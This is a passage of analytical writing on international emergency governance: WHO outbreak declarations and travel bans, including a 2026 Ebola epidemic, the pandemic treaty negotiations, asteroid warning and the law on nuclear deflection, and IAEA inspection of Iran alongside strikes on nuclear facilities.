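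However, border closures harm the countries that report outbreaks. Suppose that a government which reports an outbreak receives help worth 30 but loses 50 from travel bans, a net loss of 20. If it hides the outbreak, it loses 80 if others find out and nothing if they don't. It then does better to report only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%. The WHO's right to act on unofficial information strengthens the incentive to report by making discovery more likely. If other states followed the WHO's advice and imposed no bans, the government would always do better to report. But in November 2021, when South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, dozens of countries banned travel from southern Africa within days.

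### Ebola in 2026

On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency over an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) listed 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri. Two infected travellers had reached Uganda's capital, and there was no approved vaccine or treatment for this species of the virus. Tedros was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the expert committee, according to the text of his remarks (WHO 2026). The committee met two days later and agreed with him. In 2014 WHO did not declare an Ebola emergency until the death toll was about twelve times as high.

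After the declaration, several governments restricted travel against the WHO's advice. In its statement, the WHO said that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade, because such measures push people towards unmonitored crossings and hamper the response. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) repeated on 22 May that the organization did not recommend suspending flights or denying entry. By then Jordan and Bahrain had barred travellers from the affected countries, and Canada followed within days, according to Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026). The United States barred foreigners who had been in the region and in June urged European governments to do the same. In July it stopped its own citizens in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from flying home until they had spent 21 days in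 a third country. The European Union followed the WHO's advice and saw no need even to screen arriving passengers.

Uganda, whose cooperation Tedros had praised, closed its border with the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Anadolu Agency's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026) reported that Tedros asked governments to reconsider travel bans, warning that these could discourage honest reporting. The bans disrupted transport, as the WHO had predicted. The Dutch airline KLM cancelled its flights to Uganda because some countries would no longer admit crew members who had been there.

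By 17 November the epidemic had caused more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO 2026), making it the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. Fighting in Ituri and the lack of a vaccine would have made the epidemic hard to stop under any rules, so the toll is weak evidence about the effect of the travel bans. The toll does show that an early declaration achieves little by itself. The WHO had released $3.9 million from its emergency fund by 20 May, and any further money depended on what governments chose to give.

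### Do emergencies expand international powers?

Cremer and Kemp feared that national governments would use emergencies to tighten their control. In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the German political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen examined whether international organisations do something similar. He argues that in a crisis an organisation often takes powers that its rules don't give it and justifies them as necessary. Afterwards its members may make the new powers permanent, which he calls a ratchet, or take them back, which he calls a rollback. He says the result depends largely on which side argues more convincingly about whether the powers were necessary and proportionate.

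He takes an example of each from the WHO. In 2003 Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland advised travellers to avoid places with SARS, including Hong Kong and Toronto, and publicly criticised China for hiding the outbreak. No rule gave her authority to do either, and Canadian officials protested. But SARS was contained within months, and the Regulations of 2005 made much of what she had done lawful. After the mild influenza pandemic of 2009, the WHO's critics prevailed, and it had to publish the names of its advisers and disclose their financial interests. Its caution over Ebola in 2014 may have been partly a result of that experience.

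Kreuder-Sonnen also studied the Security Council, which after the September 2001 attacks greatly expanded a list of suspected terrorists whose money every state had to freeze. People on the list had no right to a hearing. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European Union's rules for carrying out the freeze against one of them, Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi. The following year the Council created an ombudsperson to review complaints. This was still a ratchet because the Council kept the list, although some restraints were added later.

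Kreuder-Sonnen's explanation is difficult to test because it is hard to tell how convincing an argument was except by looking at who won. The interests of powerful states could also explain some of the same results. Brundtland's measures mainly affected China, and most other governments welcomed them, while the 2009 pandemic announcement led European governments to spend a great deal of money on vaccine they did not use. Even so, his cases count against the belief that crises only ever increase the power of international bodies. Their members can take that power back, and the WHO's members did so within about two years.

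### The sovereignty objection

In 2024 the WHO's members agreed to amend the Regulations, adding a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that threatens to spread widely, overwhelm health systems and disrupt economies. Negotiators adopted only a small share of the more than 300 proposals they considered. New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025) reported that the United States formally rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025. American officials argued that the changes would give an unelected international body power in a crisis, and that it could press for lockdowns on thin evidence. They also said the WHO had not fixed its vulnerability to political pressure, especially from China, according to The Gold Report's *Just 3 Nations Reject UN Pandemic Declaration*.

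This misdescribes the law, because the amended Regulations still define the WHO's recommendations as advice and affirm each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, called the rejections misguided. The United States ignored the WHO's travel advice in both 2020 and 2026, which showed how little the WHO could compel it to do.

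The objection is more persuasive when it concerns influence. A declaration can lead travellers to cancel hotel bookings and airlines to suspend flights to the affected country, even if no one is obliged to obey it. The official who makes it answers to an assembly of governments, not to the people who lose their jobs, and in 2022 he made one against the advice of most of his experts. These are good reasons for openness about evidence and conflicts of interest, which Buchanan and Keohane's standard requires, but weaker reasons for leaving the system, because a government outside it faces the same outbreaks with less information.

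A second complaint is that an amendment binds every state that does not reject it in time, so silence counts as consent. This arrangement does well on Simmons's test, because every government knows the rule, has ten months to object, can do so by letter, and is not punished for objecting. But seven of the eleven states that rejected the amendments did so only because their parliaments needed to approve new obligations first, which suggests the deadline was too short for some democracies. Canada was one of the seven, and the amendments took effect there in May 2026. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have objected on political grounds.

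### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The WHO's members also negotiated a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which will bind only the states that ratify it. In committee on 19 May 2025, 124 states voted for it, none against, and 11 abstained, including Russia, Italy and Iran. The full assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. The United States had left the talks. The treaty will take effect after 60 ratifications, but states can't sign it yet because its most important part is unfinished.

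That part is an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of studying them. Vaccine makers need samples or genetic sequences of a new virus quickly. The countries where a virus appears want guaranteed access to the vaccine, which they did not have during the pandemic. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, while most people in rich countries had.

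The exchange is hard to arrange because the two sides deliver at different times. A country that shares a virus gives up its bargaining power immediately, while the vaccine arrives months later, when every government is under pressure to keep supplies at home. This is a commitment problem like the one over atomic weapons. Indonesia responded in 2007 by withholding bird flu samples, after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia probably could not have afforded. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on a system for influenza in which manufacturers promise part of their output in return for samples.

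The Pandemic Agreement would extend this approach to other diseases. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of its production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests. It would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. Rebel News, a Canadian outlet critical of the agreement, reports these terms in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) and acknowledges that the WHO would have no power to impose lockdowns or vaccination. Legally binding contracts signed in advance would make the promise more credible, though a government could still block exports.

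Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex and still had no final text when two more weeks of talks ended on 13 November. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, described disagreements in September over which pathogens to cover and what to require of laboratories and sequence databases. African governments want countries or regional centres to keep control of their samples and data. A manufacturer would need an access agreement with the country or centre and a separate benefit-sharing agreement with the WHO, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*.

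That would give poorer countries the leverage they lacked in 2021, but it could cause delays. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020 without conditions, and the American company Moderna finished designing its vaccine two days later. The design would have taken longer if Moderna had first needed a signed contract. Standard contracts agreed before an outbreak could avoid most of the delay, so the slow talks are worth having if they produce a result before the next pandemic, which Tedros told the negotiators in November "could arrive at any time".

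The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. The WHO had already reduced its budget by more than a fifth and cut hundreds of jobs in 2025, because of the coming American departure and cuts in other countries' foreign aid. The United States left partly because its government thought China had too much influence, but its departure has made it easier for China to gain more. China became the largest payer of membership fees, although voluntary contributions provide most of the WHO's money. NDTV reports that China has nominated Song Li, a specialist in maternal health, to succeed Tedros in 2027.

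In October 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a declaration supporting the WHO's role and the Pandemic Agreement by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina opposed. The vote shows wide acceptance of the WHO among governments. However, the declaration is not binding, and it left the terms of the annex to the negotiators in Geneva.

### Asteroid warnings after Chelyabinsk

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 19 metres across exploded some 30 kilometres above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of about 500,000 tons of TNT. More than 1,000 people went to hospital, most of them cut by window glass after they went to look at the flash. Nobody had detected the asteroid beforehand. Byers and Boley explain that objects of this size arrive every few decades but had never exploded over a populated city. An asteroid more than 140 metres across, which could devastate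 a region, strikes about once in 30,000 years. By 2023 astronomers had found only about 30% of those between 140 metres and a kilometre across.

United Nations delegates were discussing asteroids in Vienna on the day of the explosion. That December the General Assembly endorsed two new bodies. The International Asteroid Warning Network, or IAWN, links observatories and issues a formal warning when an object more than 10 metres across has at least a 1% chance of impact. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, or SMPAG, brings space agencies together to work out how they could deflect an asteroid. Five years earlier, a panel convened by an association of astronauts had proposed both bodies and a third to authorise and oversee missions, but governments did not create the third.

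In September 2022 NASA, the American space agency, showed that asteroid deflection can work by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and posed no danger to the Earth. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken nearly twelve hours, by 33 minutes.

IAWN issued its first warning in January 2025, about 2024 YR4, a newly found asteroid roughly 60 metres across. Its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 rose from just over 1% to 3.1% on 18 February, then fell almost to zero within a week. This pattern is normal as measurements improve. Suppose early measurements place the asteroid somewhere on a line that is 100 Earth widths long and includes the Earth. The chance of impact is then about 1%. If better measurements shorten the line to 32 Earth widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once the line no longer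 includes the Earth, the chance drops to zero.

A rising impact probability is therefore a poor guide to whether an asteroid will hit, but governments may have to act on it. SMPAG discussed 2024 YR4 in early February and decided to wait for more measurements. The asteroid was moving away and would soon be too faint to see until 2028. If the chance of impact had still been 3% when it disappeared, governments would have had to start building a spacecraft for a danger that would probably vanish, or wait until 2028 and have only four years left to act. The possible impact sites stretched from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia, and India was the only country among them with a large space programme.

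A 4% chance remained that the asteroid would hit the Moon, and the impact might have showered satellites with debris. In 2025 Brent Barbee of NASA and others studied whether a nuclear device could break up the asteroid before it got there. In March 2026 astronomers ruled out a lunar impact using images that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken on 18 and 26 February, as the European Space Agency confirms in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). IAWN did its job well throughout, and governments accepted its figures without dispute. Nobody had to give anything up because of those figures, so the episode tested the system's science without testing its ability to reach a decision.

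### Would a nuclear deflection be lawful?

Ramming an asteroid with a spacecraft, or slowly pulling it off course with the gravity of a heavier spacecraft, raises no special legal problem. If the asteroid is large or the warning comes late, these methods may not be enough, and a nuclear explosion may be the only option left.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way. SMPAG's lawyers hold that a nuclear device for deflecting asteroids counts as a weapon, because the treaty concerns what a device can do and not what its owner says it is for. A state therefore could not keep one in orbit. The ban applies less clearly to a device launched from the ground straight at an asteroid, which is arguably not stationed anywhere.

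The Test Ban Treaty removes that doubt for its parties by banning every nuclear explosion in space. It also forbids them to encourage or take part in such an explosion by anyone else. So if China, which never joined, sent a nuclear device, the United States and Russia might break the treaty by helping to guide it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids a nuclear power to hand a device to a country such as Japan to launch on a Japanese rocket.

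In *Exoatmospheric Plowshares*, Koplow (2019) considered several ways around these bans, including amending the treaties, leaving them, or relying on a state that had never joined. A party can leave the Test Ban Treaty on three months' notice. This makes it harder to plead necessity, because a state with eight years' warning can hardly claim that breaking the treaty was its only option. But withdrawal would also free the state from the treaty's limits on weapons tests, and other governments might fear that this was its real purpose. Nor would withdrawal help if Byers and Boley are right that a customary rule now bans such explosions for everyone.

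Koplow concludes that a binding Security Council resolution would be best, and he drafted one to cover three situations. In the first, everyone knows that a huge asteroid is coming, and he expects that governments could quickly agree to suspend the ban. In the second, the impact is uncertain or would harm only one region, as with 2024 YR4. In the third, no asteroid is approaching, but a state wants to develop and test a nuclear device in case one does. The Council would probably find the third hardest to approve, because such a test would look much like weapons development. Without a test, however, the state would have to rely on an untested device if an asteroid did approach.

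If a permanent member vetoed the resolution, the General Assembly could recommend the mission but not make it lawful. The launching state would then have to rely on a legal excuse. Besides the consent of the states concerned, SMPAG's lawyers discuss two, distress and necessity. Distress covers an act that is the only reasonable way to save lives, as long as it doesn't endanger more lives than it may save. Necessity also requires that the act not seriously harm another state's essential interests. A deflection that sent the asteroid safely past the Earth could meet these conditions, but one that put a previously safe country at risk might not.

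### Moving the point of impact

The most efficient way to deflect an asteroid is to change its speed slightly along its path so that it arrives early or late, when the Earth is somewhere else. A push from behind moves it into a slightly larger orbit that takes longer to complete, and the delay grows with every orbit. For a nearly circular orbit, the distance by which the push shifts the asteroid along its path is roughly:

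shift = 3 × change in speed × time before impact

An asteroid aimed at the Earth's centre might need to be shifted 8,000 or 9,000 kilometres to miss, because the Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres and its gravity draws in objects that would otherwise narrowly miss. A push of 1.5 centimetres per second eight years before impact would shift the asteroid about 11,400 kilometres, which is enough. The same push four years before impact would shift it only 5,700 kilometres, so it would still hit the Earth, but possibly thousands of kilometres from where it would have fallen. As the push takes effect, the predicted point of impact moves across the Earth's surface towards the edge, and a push that is too small or too late leaves that point in some country along the way.

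Suppose an asteroid is certain to kill 10 million people in one country. A deflection mission has a 90% chance of making it miss Earth and a 10% chance of only moving the impact to a second country, where it would kill 2 million people. The mission cuts the expected number of deaths from 10 million to 200,000, which is an excellent reason to launch. But it also exposes people in the second country, who would otherwise be safe, to a 10% chance of disaster for the benefit of others.

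This is why consent matters more here than in most arguments about global public goods. The second country could reasonably object, so its refusal would count under Christiano's test, but a worldwide majority vote would override it. Giving the country an absolute veto also seems wrong, since that would condemn 10 million people to protect 2 million from a much smaller risk. The better course is to find terms that would make the risk acceptable. Planners could push the asteroid in the other direction if that moved its path over the ocean, keep a second spacecraft ready to complete the deflection, or pay to evacuate the area in danger. The second country can secure such terms only if it takes part in the decision before the launch.

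Compensation law gives some protection to a state harmed by a failed attempt to deflect an asteroid. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state must pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, even if it took every reasonable care. SMPAG's lawyers think the launching state would ordinarily be liable even though the asteroid, not the spacecraft, would do the damage. They also find that no state has a legal duty to rescue another in any particular way. A government that could save its neighbours may therefore owe an enormous sum if it tries and partly fails, but would owe nothing for not trying. The lawyers suggest that states discuss liability before a mission. For example, the countries at risk could agree to limit their claims in return for a say in the plan.

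### The emergency platform

In 2021 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an "emergency platform" to speed up decisions in such emergencies, and in March 2023 he set out the details. The General Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene the platform when a crisis affected many countries and several areas of life at once. His examples included pandemics, disruptive attacks on computer networks and a major event in outer space. After he had consulted the presidents of the Assembly and the Security Council and the governments most affected, the platform would bring together states, UN agencies, development banks, companies and experts, who would make commitments and be held accountable for keeping them.

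The platform would have been temporary, with no power to bind states or override the Security Council. Guterres wanted it because governments had taken too long to organise a joint response to COVID-19, and because no agency was responsible for a crisis that spanned health, trade and finance. It might have helped with an asteroid by bringing together the countries under the asteroid's path early, though it could not have authorised a nuclear explosion.

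Several governments objected to letting the Secretary-General decide when an emergency existed. Some feared that he would intrude on their domestic affairs, and others feared that the platform would duplicate the work of existing agencies. Guterres was asking them to approve the procedure before they knew which crisis it would be used for. Agreeing in advance can make a procedure fairer, because nobody yet knows who will gain from it, but it also required governments to trust future Secretaries-General whom they had not chosen.

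World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement of plans for the United Nations, on 22 September 2024. Russia tried to add a clause barring the UN from matters within states' domestic jurisdiction, and the General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it. But the text had already moved some way towards Russia's position. Early drafts asked the Secretary-General to prepare procedures for emergency platforms. The final version does not mention these platforms and omits the standing authority to convene them, which was the main new power in the proposal. It recognises that "complex global shocks" need a coordinated response and that the Secretary-General has a role in convening states. It asks him to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within his existing authority, in consultation with governments and without duplicating other bodies' work.

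## 2015 to 2026: inspection and bombing in Iran, and the Iraqi precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency has more power than the WHO or the asteroid network because nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised to let the agency's inspectors in. But it can't force its way into a site or stop a government that breaks the promise. States that doubted the inspectors have bombed facilities under inspection, first in Iraq and later in Iran.

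### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, known as Osirak. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Israel had prevented another Holocaust and would let no enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) traces the "Begin doctrine" to the decision to bomb the reactor.

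The UN Security Council condemned the raid twelve days later by 15 votes to 0, with the United States in favour. Its *Resolution 487* (1981) called the raid a clear violation of the Charter and a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. It noted that the Agency had found Iraq's safeguards satisfactory, while Israel had never joined the treaty. It said Iraq deserved redress but imposed no penalty on Israel.

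In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter collected estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made in a year. The CIA estimated about 1 kg, the Iraqis about 2 kg, the French 4 kg and the Israelis 8 kg. A bomb needs at least 5 kg, so making enough for one would have taken about five years by the CIA's estimate but less than one by Israel's. Reiter calculates that it would also have meant moving heavy, highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Iraq would have had to hide this from the French technicians who were there every day, and France could have cut off the fuel.

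In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. The loss of the reactor also pushed Iraq onto a slower and harder route, enriching uranium, but by 1991 it was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, later said that the programme had grown from 400 people to 7,000, though Reiter shows that Hamza's accounts of other matters changed over time.

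Braut-Hegghammer's claim that no weapons programme existed before the raid can be disputed. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a weapon, in defiance of the treaty. The two accounts may differ mainly over how organised the work had to be to count as a programme, since Braut-Hegghammer found the work before 1981 aimless and disorganised.

Iraq's actions in August 1990 give defenders of the raid a better argument. After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash effort to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under safeguards, and a working Osirak might have given it more fuel. Inspection had also been unreliable. Through the 1980s the Agency's inspectors visited the sites that Iraq declared but entirely missed its secret programme, which came to light only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. In 1997 the Agency's board approved a stronger agreement,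 the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places and collect samples there.

### Evidence on strikes and on the treaty

One raid can't show whether strikes generally work. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) describes a dataset of attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941 and of cases in which a government seriously considered attacking but held back. Of the 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 whose results were studied, most took place during wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway. The wartime attacks did poorly because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. Israel carried out the only two peacetime attacks, on Osirak and on a reactor in Syria in 2007, and both caused modest delays.

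The successful attacks came long before the target country was close to having a bomb, when it had few sites and depended on foreign suppliers. International law offers the least support for an attack at that stage. A nuclear mission against an asteroid poses the same dilemma.

Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found no clear evidence that fear of retaliation or foreign criticism deterred states from attacking nuclear programs between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use a nuclear weapon or behave aggressively.

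These results rest on few cases. Governments also tend to attack the programmes they think they can hit, so past success is a poor guide to harder targets. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that strikes on Iran would work, because it had scattered its plants, might have secret ones and employed enough of its own experts to rebuild. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer added that a country with little nuclear industry might give up its programme after an attack, while one that could already produce its own bomb material, such as Iran, might speed it up.

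The Syrian raid fits her warning less well. Syria never rebuilt the reactor, and the Islamic State later captured the area where it had stood. Almost no government condemned the attack. One likely reason is that Syria had kept the reactor secret from the Agency, so nobody could say that Israel had bombed a site that inspectors were monitoring.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies of whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduces proliferation. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The main difficulty in measuring the effect is that states choose whether to join, and those that don't want a bomb may be more likely to do so. Suppose the treaty had no effect, and that governments that want a bomb pursue it in 10% of years while other governments never do. If 11%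 of members and 67% of non-members wanted a bomb, members would pursue it in an average of 1.1% of years and non-members in 6.7%, so the treaty would look very effective even though it had not changed any government's behaviour.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to overcome this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each state was to join in each year, based on its circumstances, and then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They found that members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, while non-members had a 6.65% chance. CSIS considers this the most credible statistical estimate so far, though it isn't conclusive, because a government that secretly wants a bomb will hide the evidence that would distinguish it from the others. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large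 to reverse their finding. The treaty therefore probably reduces proliferation, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the two percentages suggest.

### The 2015 agreement

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions several times when Iran did not comply. Russia and China voted for these measures. By 2013 American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months.

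In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran promised for fifteen years to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, a level suited to power stations, and to hold no more than about 203 kg of enriched uranium. It shipped about 98% of its stock abroad. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate uranium-235, and for ten years it would enrich with only 5,060 old ones. These limits raised the estimated time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb to about a year, almost the same warning time as Baruch had estimated for his own plan in 1946.

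Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily. They could also monitor uranium mills for 25 years and centrifuge workshops for 20, which made a secret plant harder to supply. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a commission of the eight participants would take up the dispute, and the whole process could take at most 24 days. A majority of five could tell Iran how to resolve the dispute, and the United States, its three European partners and the European Union held exactly five votes. Iran had therefore accepted the kind of hostile majority that Gromyko refused, though over a much narrower subject and for a limited time, and it could leave the agreement if the sanctions returned.

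The negotiators also found a way around the veto. If any participant complained that Iran had seriously broken its promises, the Council would vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If a permanent member vetoed it, the old sanctions would return automatically. Baruch had wanted penalties that no permanent member could block, and this procedure, called snapback, let any permanent member use its veto to restore the sanctions. The Council endorsed the whole arrangement by 15 votes to 0.

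The agreement had a commitment problem on each side. President Barack Obama conceded that once some of the limits lapsed, after about thirteen years, the time Iran needed to produce enough material for a bomb might shrink almost to nothing. Critics feared that Iran would use the money from sanctions relief to prepare for that day. Iran had no assurance that the next American president would keep Obama's promise, since the Senate had not ratified the agreement as a treaty. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders to point this out.

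### From withdrawal to 60%

President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the agreement had expiry dates and did not limit Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Fields notes that the Agency was certifying Iran's compliance at the time. Iran kept to the agreement's limits for another year and then began to exceed them. In February 2021 it stopped carrying out its remaining commitments, including the extra inspections. That April it began enriching uranium to 60%, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

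Enriching uranium to 60% takes nearly all the work needed to reach the 90% that weapons designers prefer. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and enrichment removes the uranium-238. At 3.67% about 26 atoms of it are left for each atom of uranium-235, and at 60% there are only two atoms of uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235. The Agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb. By June 2025 it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or enough for roughly ten bombs. Iran would still have had to build a working weapon. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that the intelligence agencies did not believe it was doing so.

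In August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, the United States tried to use the snapback procedure, arguing that it still counted as a participant under the Council's resolution. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members, including Britain and France, rejected this argument, and the sanctions did not return. Britain, France and Germany had a stronger claim when they triggered the procedure in August 2025, because they had never left the agreement. Russia and China tried to keep the sanctions lifted but failed. According to the United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*, the sanctions returned on 27 September, but several states denied that they were valid. The procedure could prevent Russia and China from blocking the sanctions, but it couldn't make either country enforce them.

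### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

The European complaint came after the first attacks. On 12 June 2025 the Agency's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations, because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, bombing nuclear sites and killing military commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June, striking Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain. The fighting lasted twelve days.

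The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that Israeli strikes had destroyed the power supply at Natanz, leaving the remaining centrifuges unusable, and had wrecked the main plant at Isfahan for converting uranium into the gas used in centrifuges. But Iran had probably moved its highly enriched uranium beforehand. Trump said the programme was "obliterated". An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed it by only months, according to NIAC's *Assessing the Fallout of Israel-U.S. Strikes on Iran*, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years.

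A second, much longer war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The most intense fighting ended in April, but exchanges of fire continued. In September American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers, and Iran struck American targets in Jordan. Iran's delegate told a United Nations conference that 168 students had died in their classrooms on the war's first day.

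Neither Israel nor the United States asked for the Security Council's approval to attack Iran in 2025 or 2026. In 2025 Israel told the Council that it faced an imminent threat to its existence, and the United States said it was acting in collective self-defence of Israel. Israeli officials also argued that the strikes were part of an existing conflict, since Iran and Israel had fired on each other in 2024 and Iran armed groups that attacked Israel. This second argument has more support in the Charter because it relies on actual attacks, but many lawyers hold that a state needs a fresh justification to resume fighting after months of quiet. The claim of an imminent threat is weaker, because Iran's ability to enrich uranium for a bomb within days did not mean it had decided to build one, let alone use it. Trump has long said that the purpose of the 2026 war was to keep Iran from building a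 nuclear weapon, which on its own describes a preventive use of force.

The attacks also fit badly with the test of last resort that the High-level Panel proposed in 2004. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military interventions, notes that Oman had just confirmed another round of talks when Israel struck in 2025. On 27 February 2026, the day before the second war, Oman's foreign minister said the latest talks had made significant progress. An Israeli official told Reuters that the two governments had planned the attack for months and fixed the date weeks in advance. Mediators have reason to sound hopeful, and the talks might still have failed, but the attackers struck before the outcome was known. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) also argues that the first strikes had already largely neutralised the nuclear programme by then,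 and that the later ones increasingly hit Iran's conventional forces.

The United States voted in 1981 to condemn a strike on an inspected reactor, but in 2025 and 2026 it carried out such strikes itself and could veto any resolution against them.

### What the inspectors can no longer see

Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day before June 2025, but Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes. In September 2025 the Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on steps to bring the inspectors back. Iran dropped the agreement that autumn after United Nations sanctions returned. On 13 November 2026 the Agency reported that it still could not verify the location or condition of the uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It had recently visited only the power station at Bushehr.

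| | Under the 2015 agreement | Just before the June 2025 strikes | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 60% | Unknown |
| Enriched uranium | At most about 203 kg | 440.9 kg at 60% and 8,599.6 kg at lower levels | The same amounts, unverified |
| Estimated time to a bomb's worth of material | About a year | About a week | Unknown |
| Inspection | Enrichment plants, mills and centrifuge workshops | Near-daily visits to declared sites | Bushehr only |

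Iran gives two reasons for keeping inspectors out. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible". In November 2026 Iran argued that it has no legal duty to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. The first reason is plausible for a collapsed tunnel in wartime, but Iran has also declined to tell the Agency what happened to the uranium, which it could do without anyone entering a tunnel. In the same report, quoted by Arab News, the Agency accepted that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation" but still called the lack of information a serious proliferation concern.

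Iranian officials accuse the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' findings as cover for war. Attacks followed the Agency's findings in both 2025 and 2026, but this doesn't show that the findings caused them. The United States has since offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran says the offer could tempt inspectors to spy. The threat of punishment discourages openness, as the threat of travel bans does during epidemics. A government that fears bombing may conclude that inspectors will mainly help its enemies choose targets.

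On 9 September 2026 the Agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against the resolution, which cited the old investigation into uranium traces. Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the decision had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter, Arms Control Today reports. A similar referral in 2006 had led to binding demands and sanctions because Russia and China agreed to them. Relations among the permanent members had since changed under the same Charter rules. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the new resolution "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council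 over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

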